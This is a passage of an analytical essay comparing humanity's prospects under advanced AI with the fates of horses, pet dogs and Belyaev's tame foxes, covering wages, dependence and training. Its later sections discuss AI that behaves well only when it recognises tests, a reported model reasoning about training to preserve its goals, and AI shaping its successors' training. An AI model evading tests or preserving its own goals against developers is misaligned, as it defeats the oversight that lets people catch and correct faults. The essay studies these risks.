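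Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on what those loads are worth. At 50 cents a load, the horse adds $2 a day, well above its daily upkeep of $1. If other farmers buy tractors and the price of hauling falls to 20 cents, the horse adds only 80 cents and the farmer will want to sell it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection about people, noting that the principle doesn't predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* notes that a century ago someone could have used the economists' argument to promise horses a secure future.

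The principle also compares trading only with being left alone, so it leaves open whether the stronger side could gain more by taking what the weaker side has. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. He notes that Europeans traded with Native Americans but could often gain more by taking their land.

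Horses also needed land. Feeding horses and mules took about 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. A horse was worth keeping only if it produced more than its owner could get by using the land that fed it for something else.

### Whether people could still earn a living

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. His reason is that AI needs computing power, which is limited, and people don't. In his example, a certain amount of computing can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200, and anything else the doctor could do is worth less. Together they produce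 $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient.

Smith reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026 and stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not guaranteed. It might not happen if AI and people compete for something both need, such as energy or land. He thinks horses were replaced for a similar reason, since they used city land and human time that had become more valuable elsewhere. He therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

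Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about wages. He considers AI that can do every human job, including physical ones, so that adding more AI has the same effect as adding more workers. In his model, total output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is what one more worker adds:

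wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and AI makes the workforce 100 times larger. If nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold and *b* is 0.4, wages stay the same. But production also needs land and other things that investment can't increase, so *b* may be lower. If *b* is 0.3, wages fall by about 37% unless technology improves enough to offset the drop.

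Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years. He doubts it could do so forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors' labour became scarcer. But if machines can do the work, wages could fall to whatever it costs to run a machine. He gives a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

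Yudkowsky is less concerned with wages than with whether people would keep what they need to live. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence could leave the Earth its share and still use almost all of the light. But it would need a reason to do so. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. He doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, and he wouldn't pay someone $77 for a biscuit that he can buy for less elsewhere.

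These writers disagree mainly about what will be scarce and whose property will be safe. Smith's argument is sound as long as AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. He adds that AI's time would become more valuable as society grew richer, so there would always be something better for it to do than the least productive human jobs. But as AI's time became more valuable, it would also become more profitable to use farmland and electricity, which people need to live, to create more AI. Smith also assumes that people own the AI, though he says this might change. Barnett allows that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. A misaligned superintelligence might have no reason to respect anyone's property.

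### What people have that horses lacked

Leontief didn't think people had to share the horses' fate. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. He joked in the 1983 chapter that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged the cost to the defence budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and state payments on top of wages.

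The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee contrast human workers with horses in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). People can own capital as well as sell their labour, and can vote for laws that share out the gains. They are also customers, and they often want to deal with other people. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007) adds that horses could learn only a few jobs and didn't protest when their owners sold them.

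In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect these differences to make most people much richer even if wages collapse. Their company works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They point to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens live very well on the proceeds. They also compare future workers to the children who stopped working on farms and in factories as machines made families richer. Those children benefited from losing their jobs because their parents wanted them to do well and governments built schools for them.

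But Qatar's citizens live well because the state favours them and can send the migrants home. People would be in a similar position only if they could still direct the AI systems that did their work. Being customers would also protect people less than it might seem, because without wages they could buy things only with income from property or the state, and companies could sell to one another and to a few rich owners instead.

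Voting is probably the best protection against ordinary unemployment, but it could weaken gradually. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If machines did all of this, officials would have less to lose by ignoring voters, and strikes would no longer threaten anyone. People could lose much of their influence this way without any AI attacking them or even seeking power.

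### Signs of replacement in jobs and pay

Leontief's forecast has so far been wrong for people in general. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but has been far lower for most of the time since. Smith reports on Noahpinion that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after adjusting for inflation.

A fall in workers' share of national income would not by itself show that AI was making people obsolete, because workers' total pay can rise even as their share falls. If national income grew by 4% while workers' share fell from 60% to 59%, their total pay would rise by about 2%.

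Productivity is a more direct test of whether AI is replacing workers. Leontief noted that the harvest per horse rose steadily as tractors replaced horses, because farms produced the same harvest with fewer horses. If AI were replacing workers in large numbers, output per hour should rise unusually fast, though better tools can also raise it without replacing anyone.

Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay for mental work is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI. That would be a serious loss for many people, but much less severe than the replacement of horses.

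If AI replaces workers, the first sign may be a drop in hiring, much as breeders cut back on foals while most farms still had horses. But employers also hire less when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people a few years earlier. The evidence of replacement would be much stronger if pay and hiring fell mainly in the jobs AI does best, while the companies cutting back produced as much as before.

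## Dogs: living under the care of a more capable species

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler thought people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that people would eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

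Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. He argued that people look after their animals because they depend on the animals, and that machines would depend on people to fuel, repair and build them. He even thought people would probably be better off than before. But he noted that this complete dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which seemed a long way off. In his last paragraphs he called for people to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they couldn't, their servitude had already begun. Parts of the letter are plainly a joke, but people still hold both of its views of such a future, that it would be comfortable and that it would be slavery.

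Dogs are a better example for the comfortable view than horses, whose numbers collapsed once engines could do their work. Most pet dogs in rich countries do no work, and people keep them anyway.

Later writers mostly stopped using the horse as an analogy but continued to use the dog. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) quotes a remark that Life magazine attributed in 1970 to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. It says that if computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck the computers might keep them as pets.

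Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, found the idea reassuring. He told a conference in 2015 that in hundreds of years robots would be in charge and would treat people much as people treat dogs, which would be "really good for humans". He had once been afraid of AI but now thought machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, including humans (Snyder, 2015, *Apple's co-founder*). ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* adds that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated.

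Musk made the same comparison a few months earlier, but as a warning. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he said that if an AI could rapidly improve itself, people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". The conversation moved on to an AI that would get rid of violent humans and keep and breed the docile ones. Musk also worried that an AI with the goal of making people happy might capture everyone and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains.

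### How dogs live

There are several thousand dogs for every grey wolf, the dog's closest wild relative. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* puts the world's dog population at around 700 million, and *Estimation of free-roaming dog populations using Google Street View* cites an estimate of more than 990 million. Biologists usually put the number of grey wolves at 200,000 to 250,000. People fed and sheltered dogs, which descend from wolves, but wiped out wild wolves across much of western Europe and the United States, largely to protect livestock.

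Few dogs live like the Labrador Musk had in mind. About three-quarters of them roam freely, and people keep the other roughly 200 million in a home or yard or on a lead. Many free-roaming dogs have owners who let them wander. *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration* reports that fewer than 10% are truly ownerless, but that free-roaming dogs often suffer from hunger, illness and lack of care. All these figures are rough, since most countries don't count their dogs.

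A confined dog usually eats better than a free-roaming one and sees a vet, but its owner decides when it goes out, which other dogs it meets and whether it has puppies. Most American owners have their dogs sterilised, while Norwegian law generally forbids the operation on a healthy dog without a good reason, but people make the decision in both countries.

Owners also decide when a dog dies. This can be a kindness when the dog is in incurable pain, but shelters also kill healthy dogs that nobody wants. *Reproductive Control in Dogs* repeats an estimate of 2.7 million healthy dogs and cats killed a year, which appears to be an old figure for the United States alone. American shelters killed about 390,000 dogs in 2019, according to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Shelter killing has fallen a lot because people changed their minds about what they owed to unwanted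 pets.

### Flat-faced breeds

Neglect causes much of the suffering of free-roaming dogs, but pugs and bulldogs, whose owners are often devoted to them, can suffer because of how they were bred. Breeders gave these dogs shorter and shorter muzzles, but the soft palate and tongue did not shrink to match, so they crowd the airway. Many of the dogs also have very narrow nostrils. The resulting disorder, brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), makes breathing noisy and can make it hard to exercise, sleep or cool down. Severe cases can be fatal.

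Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, examined 898 dogs of 14 short-skulled breeds. They listened to each dog's breathing through a stethoscope, had it run for three minutes and listened again. Grade 0 meant no abnormal noise, Grade 1 meant noise they could hear only through the stethoscope, Grade 2 meant noise they could hear without it, and Grade 3 meant the dog couldn't exercise properly or was struggling to breathe. The table compares some of their results with figures for the three most popular flat-faced breeds from a 2016 study.

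| Breed | Share of dogs at Grade 0 |
|---|---|
| Pug (2016) | 7% |
| French bulldog (2016) | 10% |
| Bulldog (2016) | 10.9% |
| Pekingese | 10.9% |
| Japanese Chin | 17.4% |
| King Charles spaniel | 39.8% |
| Maltese | 97% |

A Grade 1 dog isn't ill in any way its owner would notice, so the table overstates how many dogs need treatment. *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners* puts the figure at about half for the three popular breeds. Owners also volunteered their dogs for the 2026 study, so the sample may not be typical. A flat face only partly explains the disorder. Muzzle length accounted for about 16% of the variation in whether dogs had signs of it, and King Charles spaniels did much better than their very flat faces would suggest.

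The disorder interferes with almost everything the worst affected dogs do. *'Teleonomes in Tatters'* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 56% of dogs referred for airway surgery had serious trouble sleeping. Some slept sitting up, or with an object in their mouth to hold the airway open. In a heat experiment, researchers had to withdraw five of 52 flat-faced dogs for struggling to breathe, but none of the 53 other dogs.

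Flat-faced dogs also tend to die younger, though one common figure exaggerates this. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* gives French bulldogs in the United Kingdom a life expectancy at birth of 4.5 years. The breed had recently become fashionable, and in 2019 it made up 7% of British dogs under a year old but only 3% of all dogs. When most of a breed is young, most of the dogs that die are young too, which probably lowers the figure. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) used records of 584,734 dogs, both living and dead. The median lifespans in its *Author Correction* are 9.8 years for both French bulldogs and bulldogs, 11.6 for pugs and 13.1 for Labradors.

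Few owners can have wanted any of this. The Danish paper cites a British study in which appearance influenced buyers of flat-faced dogs most, and health mattered less to them than to buyers of other breeds. McGreevy and colleagues add that some people choose these dogs because they want one that needs little exercise. Many owners and vets came to regard the snorting as normal for the breed. In Britain, the Kennel Club's standard for pugs said they should never look "lean and leggy", although extra weight makes the breathing disorder worse. The club has since removed the word "lean".

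People have begun to correct the problem. Breeders can have dogs' breathing graded before mating them, and *BOAS in the Boston Terrier* reports that the Netherlands has introduced a ban affecting several flat-faced breeds. But Charles Darwin described the heads of bulldogs and pugs as "monstrosities" as early as 1868. A pug can't tell its owner that breathing isn't supposed to be this hard, and it has probably never known anything else. The correction had to wait until enough people noticed and cared, and meanwhile the French bulldog became the most popular registered breed in the United States.

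### What an AI might want people for

Dogs did well because they suited human purposes. The wolves that became dogs at least 15,000 years ago could live near people, eat their leftovers, and help with guarding and hunting. People then bred the ones they liked best, favouring tameness among other qualities. *First assessment of population size, population dynamics, and carrying capacity* attributes the dog's worldwide spread to its dependence on people, which freed it from the natural limits on most wild animals.

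An AI would need some reason of its own to keep people. Their work is unlikely to be a lasting reason, since machines replaced most working horses. People keep most pet dogs today for companionship, but that depends on needs people had before they had dogs. Humans evolved to live in groups and to care for helpless infants, and a dog that gazes up at its owner benefits from both. McGreevy and colleagues report that flat-faced dogs make eye contact more readily and follow a pointing finger better than other dogs, so they may benefit even more. An AI might not need company, or might prefer the company of other AIs.

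Curiosity is another reason an AI might keep people. 快科技 reports that Musk hopes a curious AI would want humanity to continue, and even to spread to other planets. A machine that does every job better than people could still find them interesting, even if it didn't need their work. But Carl Akeley's curiosity about gorillas led him to kill some before he campaigned to protect them. An AI could also satisfy its curiosity by keeping only a small population of people, or by studying detailed records of people who no longer existed.

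People's treatment of wolves gives some support to Wozniak's idea that machines would preserve nature. In 1995 and 1996 the American government released 31 wolves in Yellowstone National Park, about 70 years after its own hunters had removed the last packs. Most of the people who wanted the wolves back had no practical use for them. But people had set aside the park and planned the wolves' return, and ranching still took priority on much of the land outside it.

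Even if an AI wanted to keep people, what happened to them would depend on which human qualities it valued. Breeding pugs for the round faces that owners love damaged their ability to breathe. Similarly, an AI that valued human gratitude might produce people who were very grateful but could do little else. Musk's example of people kept happy with injections is an extreme case. An AI with advanced biotechnology might also change people much faster than breeders changed dogs, because breeders had to wait for each new generation.

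### Whether comfortable dependence is acceptable

Dogs survive very well as a species. Their wellbeing ranges from excellent to miserable, and they have hardly any control over what people do with them. Whether their position would be good for humans depends largely on how much control matters when survival and wellbeing are secure.

This seems not to matter much to Wozniak. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is similarly cheerful about a world in which corporations run by machines provide cheaper goods and more leisure. It predicts that machines will look after people better than people do, and will be motivated to do so "at least for a while". In support of this view, billions of people already have very little say over the governments and markets that shape their lives, and someone who is hungry or seriously ill might gladly exchange that small influence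 for security.

Russell, by contrast, considers the enfeeblement of people in his lotus-eater future a failure, even though they are safe and comfortable. He wants machines to help people get what they want and to let people switch them off.

Sparrow argues that even a perfectly friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who says that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never does so. A dog allowed to roam the house is still dominated, because its owner could shut it in a cage tomorrow. A well-run democracy's government doesn't dominate its citizens, because they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it. People couldn't remove a superintelligence, so they would spend their lives trying to please it, as dogs do with their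 owners. Sparrow thinks this is a strong reason to stop research that might produce one.

Sparrow and Russell therefore disagree about whether people remain in control of a machine that defers to them. Sparrow thinks they don't if the machine could stop deferring whenever it liked. Designers might try to make it unable to want to stop, but he doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence. If they did, it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what people need.

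The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who would have the power to interfere in everyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, even a perfectly good God. Luck also imagines a corrupted humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to building one. A friendly AI would prevent this, but only if it could overrule people. Luck concludes that people, like children with good parents, should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

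Luck shows that being dominated isn't always the worst option, but he admits he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold that power. The comparison with parents also leaves out that children grow up, and that courts can take a child away from abusive parents. A dog never outgrows its owner's care, and people might never outgrow a superintelligence's care either. Luck's argument also treats God as perfectly good by definition, whereas an AI's makers would have to get its aims right.

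Flat-faced dogs give even someone who cares only about wellbeing a reason to want control over their own life. Dog owners mean well and are much more intelligent than their dogs, yet for more than a century they have favored faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe, partly because the dogs couldn't object. People could at least tell an AI what was wrong, but if the AI had the final say, that would help only if it acted on what they said. Control doesn't guarantee a good life either, since a street dog chooses where it goes and may still go hungry.

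The apparent contentment of dogs is weak evidence that dependence is good for the dependent species, because people bred dogs to be happy in human company. An AI that managed human reproduction could similarly breed people to be happy under its care. Their descendants might sincerely say that they wanted nothing else, but people today could still reasonably object to the plan.

Dependence is much easier to accept when the weaker party can get out of it. Someone who moves into a care home gives up much of their control, but can complain to an inspector, call a relative or move out. If people kept comparable powers over an AI that looked after them, most of Sparrow's objection would disappear, but they would no longer be in a pet's position.

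## Tame foxes: what it changes that humans make AI

Most families can trust a Labrador with their children because generations of breeders kept the friendly dogs and got rid of the ones that bit. Apes never had that kind of influence over humans, but developers have it over AI because they choose what to train a model for, how to test it and who may use it. Carlsmith, who gives this difference the most weight, considers three things a developer can try to control: an AI's aims, its abilities and the situations it meets. A developer could, for example, reward honest answers, avoid teaching a model to hack and keep it off the internet.

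Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. In a footnote he calls the comparison between evolution and today's training methods "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many of those descendants use contraception. A process can select consistently for one result and still produce minds that want something else.

### Bred to serve

Some sceptics go further and expect AI to be like a domestic animal. In 2017 the writer Edward Clint argued that people bred dogs to serve them and would make AI to serve them too. A similar argument applies to livestock. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* describes a theory that herders unintentionally made cattle, sheep and pigs more docile by killing the males that were dangerous to keep, so that later generations descended from calmer animals.

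In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to Clint by asking sarcastically whether no dog or human with a domesticated upbringing has ever been dangerous. They are right that breeding an animal to serve doesn't guarantee it will be safe, but Clint could reply that nearly all dogs are. Their answer is more convincing when we consider how much harm a failure could do. A vicious dog injures a few people before someone stops it, and other owners can learn from what happened, whereas a superintelligence that turned vicious might leave nobody able to stop it or learn from it.

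Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also discuss a writer who expects an AI to treat people better than people treat dogs, because people will have created the AI and dogs did not create people. This assumes that an AI would feel something like gratitude, and they object that nobody has given a reason to expect that.

### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known attempt to breed a friendly animal from a mostly unfriendly population began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting only for tameness would also produce floppy ears, patchy coats and other traits that Darwin noticed in domestic animals. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, from Soviet fur farms. His team put a gloved hand into each fox's cage and watched how it reacted. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms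 Behavioral QTL*, the team first excluded fearful and aggressive foxes, then selected for friendliness.

The team bred only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. *Human Social Evolution* gives a roughly consistent single figure of about 10%. Lyudmila Trut took over the experiment after Belyaev died in 1985. In 1999 she reported that the foxes she called the elite, which whimpered for attention and licked people as puppies do, made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% by the late 1990s.

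Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict progress of this kind:

change per generation = heritability × how far the chosen parents are above average

Heritability is the share of the variation that comes from genes, and Trut put it at about 35% for the foxes' reaction to people. If friendliness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% of females average 1.40 above it. Parents chosen from these groups average 1.73, so each generation should gain about 0.35 × 1.73 = 0.6 standard deviations. After ten generations at that rate, the typical fox would be as friendly as the friendliest fox in a billion from the starting population. Real progress slows as the useful variation runs out, but selection can produce animals unlike any of the founders without new mutations.

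Belyaev's team also bred a second line for aggression. *Fear and Foxes* reports that after more than 50 generations the two lines differ clearly in behaviour and genes, and that the tame foxes have less of the stress hormone ACTH in their blood. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison of up to 19 foxes from a line bred for tameness with about ten ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The tame foxes were more willing to eat in front of people. They also had less cortisol, another stress hormone, both before and after someone caught and held them. Crosses between the two groups were in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the tame foxes are calmer and don't just act calm.

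### Where the foxes came from

Belyaev started with farmed foxes, though in the popular version of the story he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces his foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Most foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young, so the farms depended on the few that coped. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, who promoted the fur industry, holding one of his foxes in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

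Belyaev began with foxes that had already been bred in captivity for decades. He also tried wild river otters, but gave up because few bred in captivity. Rats that already lived near people changed markedly within 13 generations. Selection seems to work quickly when some of the animals already have the desired temperament.

AI developers also start with plenty of material, because the human writing that a language model learns from includes kindness and honesty as well as cruelty and deceit. Later training can strengthen these existing patterns. This helps to explain why developers can make a model polite fairly quickly, but it also means that the patterns for bad behaviour were there from the start.

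### Traits nobody selected for

Lord and colleagues accept that Belyaev's foxes became tamer, but they doubt that tameness brought the other famous changes with it. Several of those changes were rare, and some had already appeared in Canada:

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected farm foxes | Seen earlier on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
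| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The Canadian farmers had bred foxes for white markings. Both groups in Siberia descended from a small number of foxes, so chance alone could have produced large differences between them. The researchers could also see which foxes had spots or curled tails and may have favoured them without realising it.

Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of these points about the foxes' origins, but argue that Lord's criteria are so strict that they exclude traits most domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that the only trait all domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of what people mean by "domestic".

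The foxes are therefore weaker evidence than many people suppose for the idea that selecting for one trait changes others. The breathing problems of pugs are better evidence. But one possible by-product of breeding tame foxes is relevant to AI. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2005 that pups from the tame line were about as good as dog puppies at following human gestures, and better than ordinary farm foxes, though nobody had bred them for this. They may simply have paid more attention because they weren't afraid. If training an AI to please people also makes it better at reading them, it will become more helpful but also better able to mislead them.

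### How training differs from breeding

Developers have far more influence over an AI than Belyaev had over his foxes. Choosing one male in 20 gives a breeder about 4.3 bits of influence, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. As the If Anyone Builds It supplement explains, training calculates how changing each of a model's billions or trillions of parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would affect its performance. It then adjusts them all slightly, and can repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times in a few months. Developers can also give copies of a model the same test under thousands of conditions, examine some of what happens inside it, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

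This is why Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. He imagined people breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, with the smartest of the friendly humans always in charge of the programme. He thought this could plausibly keep working until it produced humans far more capable than anyone alive today. But in the same essay he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI had a good chance of disempowering humanity.

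Tigers illustrate one objection to this optimism. They are bright orange, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers never needed to evolve green fur to hunt them. Similarly, a developer can correct only what some test detects, and an AI might be very strange in ways that no test measures. Breeders get fewer such surprises because a fox pup has much the same brain and body as its parents. However, developers can give a model billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and training tends to favour fairly simple patterns that fit the examples. That may leave less room for strange aims than the tiger comparison implies. Nobody yet knows whether the simplest pattern that fits the training is the one the developers intended.

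### When the animal understands the test

Belyaev's tame foxes knew nothing about his breeding plans, but an AI may know that it is in training, that developers will change it if it gives certain answers, and that they will give it more freedom if it does well. It could then behave well either because it wants what its developers want or because it expects to benefit.

Repeated testing works much better on foxes than it would on an AI that can recognise tests. If a fearful fox has a one in ten chance of seeming calm on any given day, its chance of passing six independent tests is one in a million. Now suppose an AI with bad aims behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of them. Its chance of passing 100 tests in a row is 37% (0.99 to the hundredth power), and its chance of passing 500 is less than 1%, so testing can still catch it. But this assumes that its mistakes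 are independent. If it can recognise every kind of test its developers know how to build, running more of them won't help.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low. METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Similarly, a pet fox is fairly safe even if its breeder misjudged its temperament, because it is small, but an AI loses that kind of safety as it becomes more capable.

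Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported the same month that a model called GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. This could be reassuring, but Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. Training may still be shaping such a model very successfully, but the model's behaviour in training then partly reflects its plans for the training, which was never true of the foxes.

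### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests. They decide that an owl could do the work, look after their young and watch for the neighbourhood cat. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests they first learn how to tame one. The leader replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. Most of the flock flies off to search, and the two or three who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

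One objection is that the fable assumes the danger it is meant to illustrate. Owls evolved over millions of years to eat small birds, but an AI need not start out with a drive to harm people. The sparrows also plan to raise a single wild owl, which might tame that bird but would not produce inherited changes like those Belyaev's breeding produced in foxes. And AI developers have had years of practice on systems weaker than themselves, as if the sparrows had raised a series of owls, starting with ones smaller than a sparrow.

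The fable is more convincing as a warning about doing things in the wrong order. An AI could harm people without having an appetite for them, just as miners harm gorillas without wanting to eat them. Practising on weak systems helps only if the methods still work on strong ones, and METR's review is a reminder that people can mistake a lack of ability for good aims. Scronkfinkle could accept every objection to the fable and still ask why the flock is putting so much more effort into finding the egg than into learning to tame an owl.

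### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested a more hopeful comparison. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because it would be much smarter than people. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he admitted he didn't know how to do it technically. He expected that an AI with these instincts would not want to lose them, because it wouldn't want people to die.

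That last point is a strength of the proposal. A mother would usually refuse a pill that would make her stop loving her child, so an AI with the right kind of care might protect that care even while improving itself. But an AI would have the same reason to protect care that was slightly mistaken, which is the worry Apollo raised about GLM-5.3.

It is also unclear whether training would produce care at all. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that natural selection sometimes produced genuine friendship because it had to build a whole brain from a small set of genes, and making people truly friendly was simpler than giving them complete instructions for when to pretend. Training can store vast numbers of separate patterns in a model, so it has less need of that shortcut. A model can learn what a loving mother would say without loving anyone, just as it can predict what a drunk person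 would say without being drunk. This is a reason for doubt but not proof, because training also somewhat favors simple solutions.

Parental care in animals can be narrow or misdirected too. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because its begging triggers their feeding response. An AI that had learned to respond to signs of human happiness might likewise prefer something that showed those signs more strongly than people do.

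The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke at the same conference and disagreed with Hinton for a different reason. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and people's ability to act for themselves. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and which doctor it sees. Hinton's proposal is mainly about survival and wellbeing and would leave most of the control with the AI.

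### Who does the choosing

Belyaev's successors could select for one trait over decades because they didn't have to compete with other fox breeders for sales. The farmers on Prince Edward Island bred the jet-black or white-marked foxes that they hoped would sell. Their docile foxes also seemed to have more young. AI companies are more like these farmers. They want their models to behave well, partly because customers want that, but they also need to release models soon that are as capable as their competitors'.

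Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy share Hendrycks's worry that careless developers will get ahead. If that happens, it is misleading to say "humans" choose what AI will be like. Each company chooses for itself, and the result may depend on the least careful company able to build a superintelligence. Rules binding every developer would bring the choice closer to one that humanity makes as a whole, but governments have not yet agreed on any.

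In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks exaggerates the effect of competition. In their view, blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but a market in which intelligent people choose between products is closer to domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes the same argument, using the gentleness of most dogs as an example. Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation, a risky technology that companies developed in a competitive market.

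The comparison with aviation works as long as people can see the failures. A plane crash is obvious, and passengers on other flights survive to demand safer planes. But customers can't punish a company for an AI's hidden aims if the AI behaves well until it no longer needs its customers. Some buyers also don't want a gentle product. People have bred dogs to guard and fight, and armies may want AI for similar purposes.

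Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a similar distinction that the researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AI reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. The article accepts the distinction but argues that the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

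Human control over AI's development could also weaken without any AI escaping. Belyaev's foxes had no part in choosing which of them would breed, whereas companies already use AI for part of the research that produces their next models. If a model with slightly wrong aims helps write its successor's training data and tests, people may still make the final decision, but they will be choosing among options the model has prepared.
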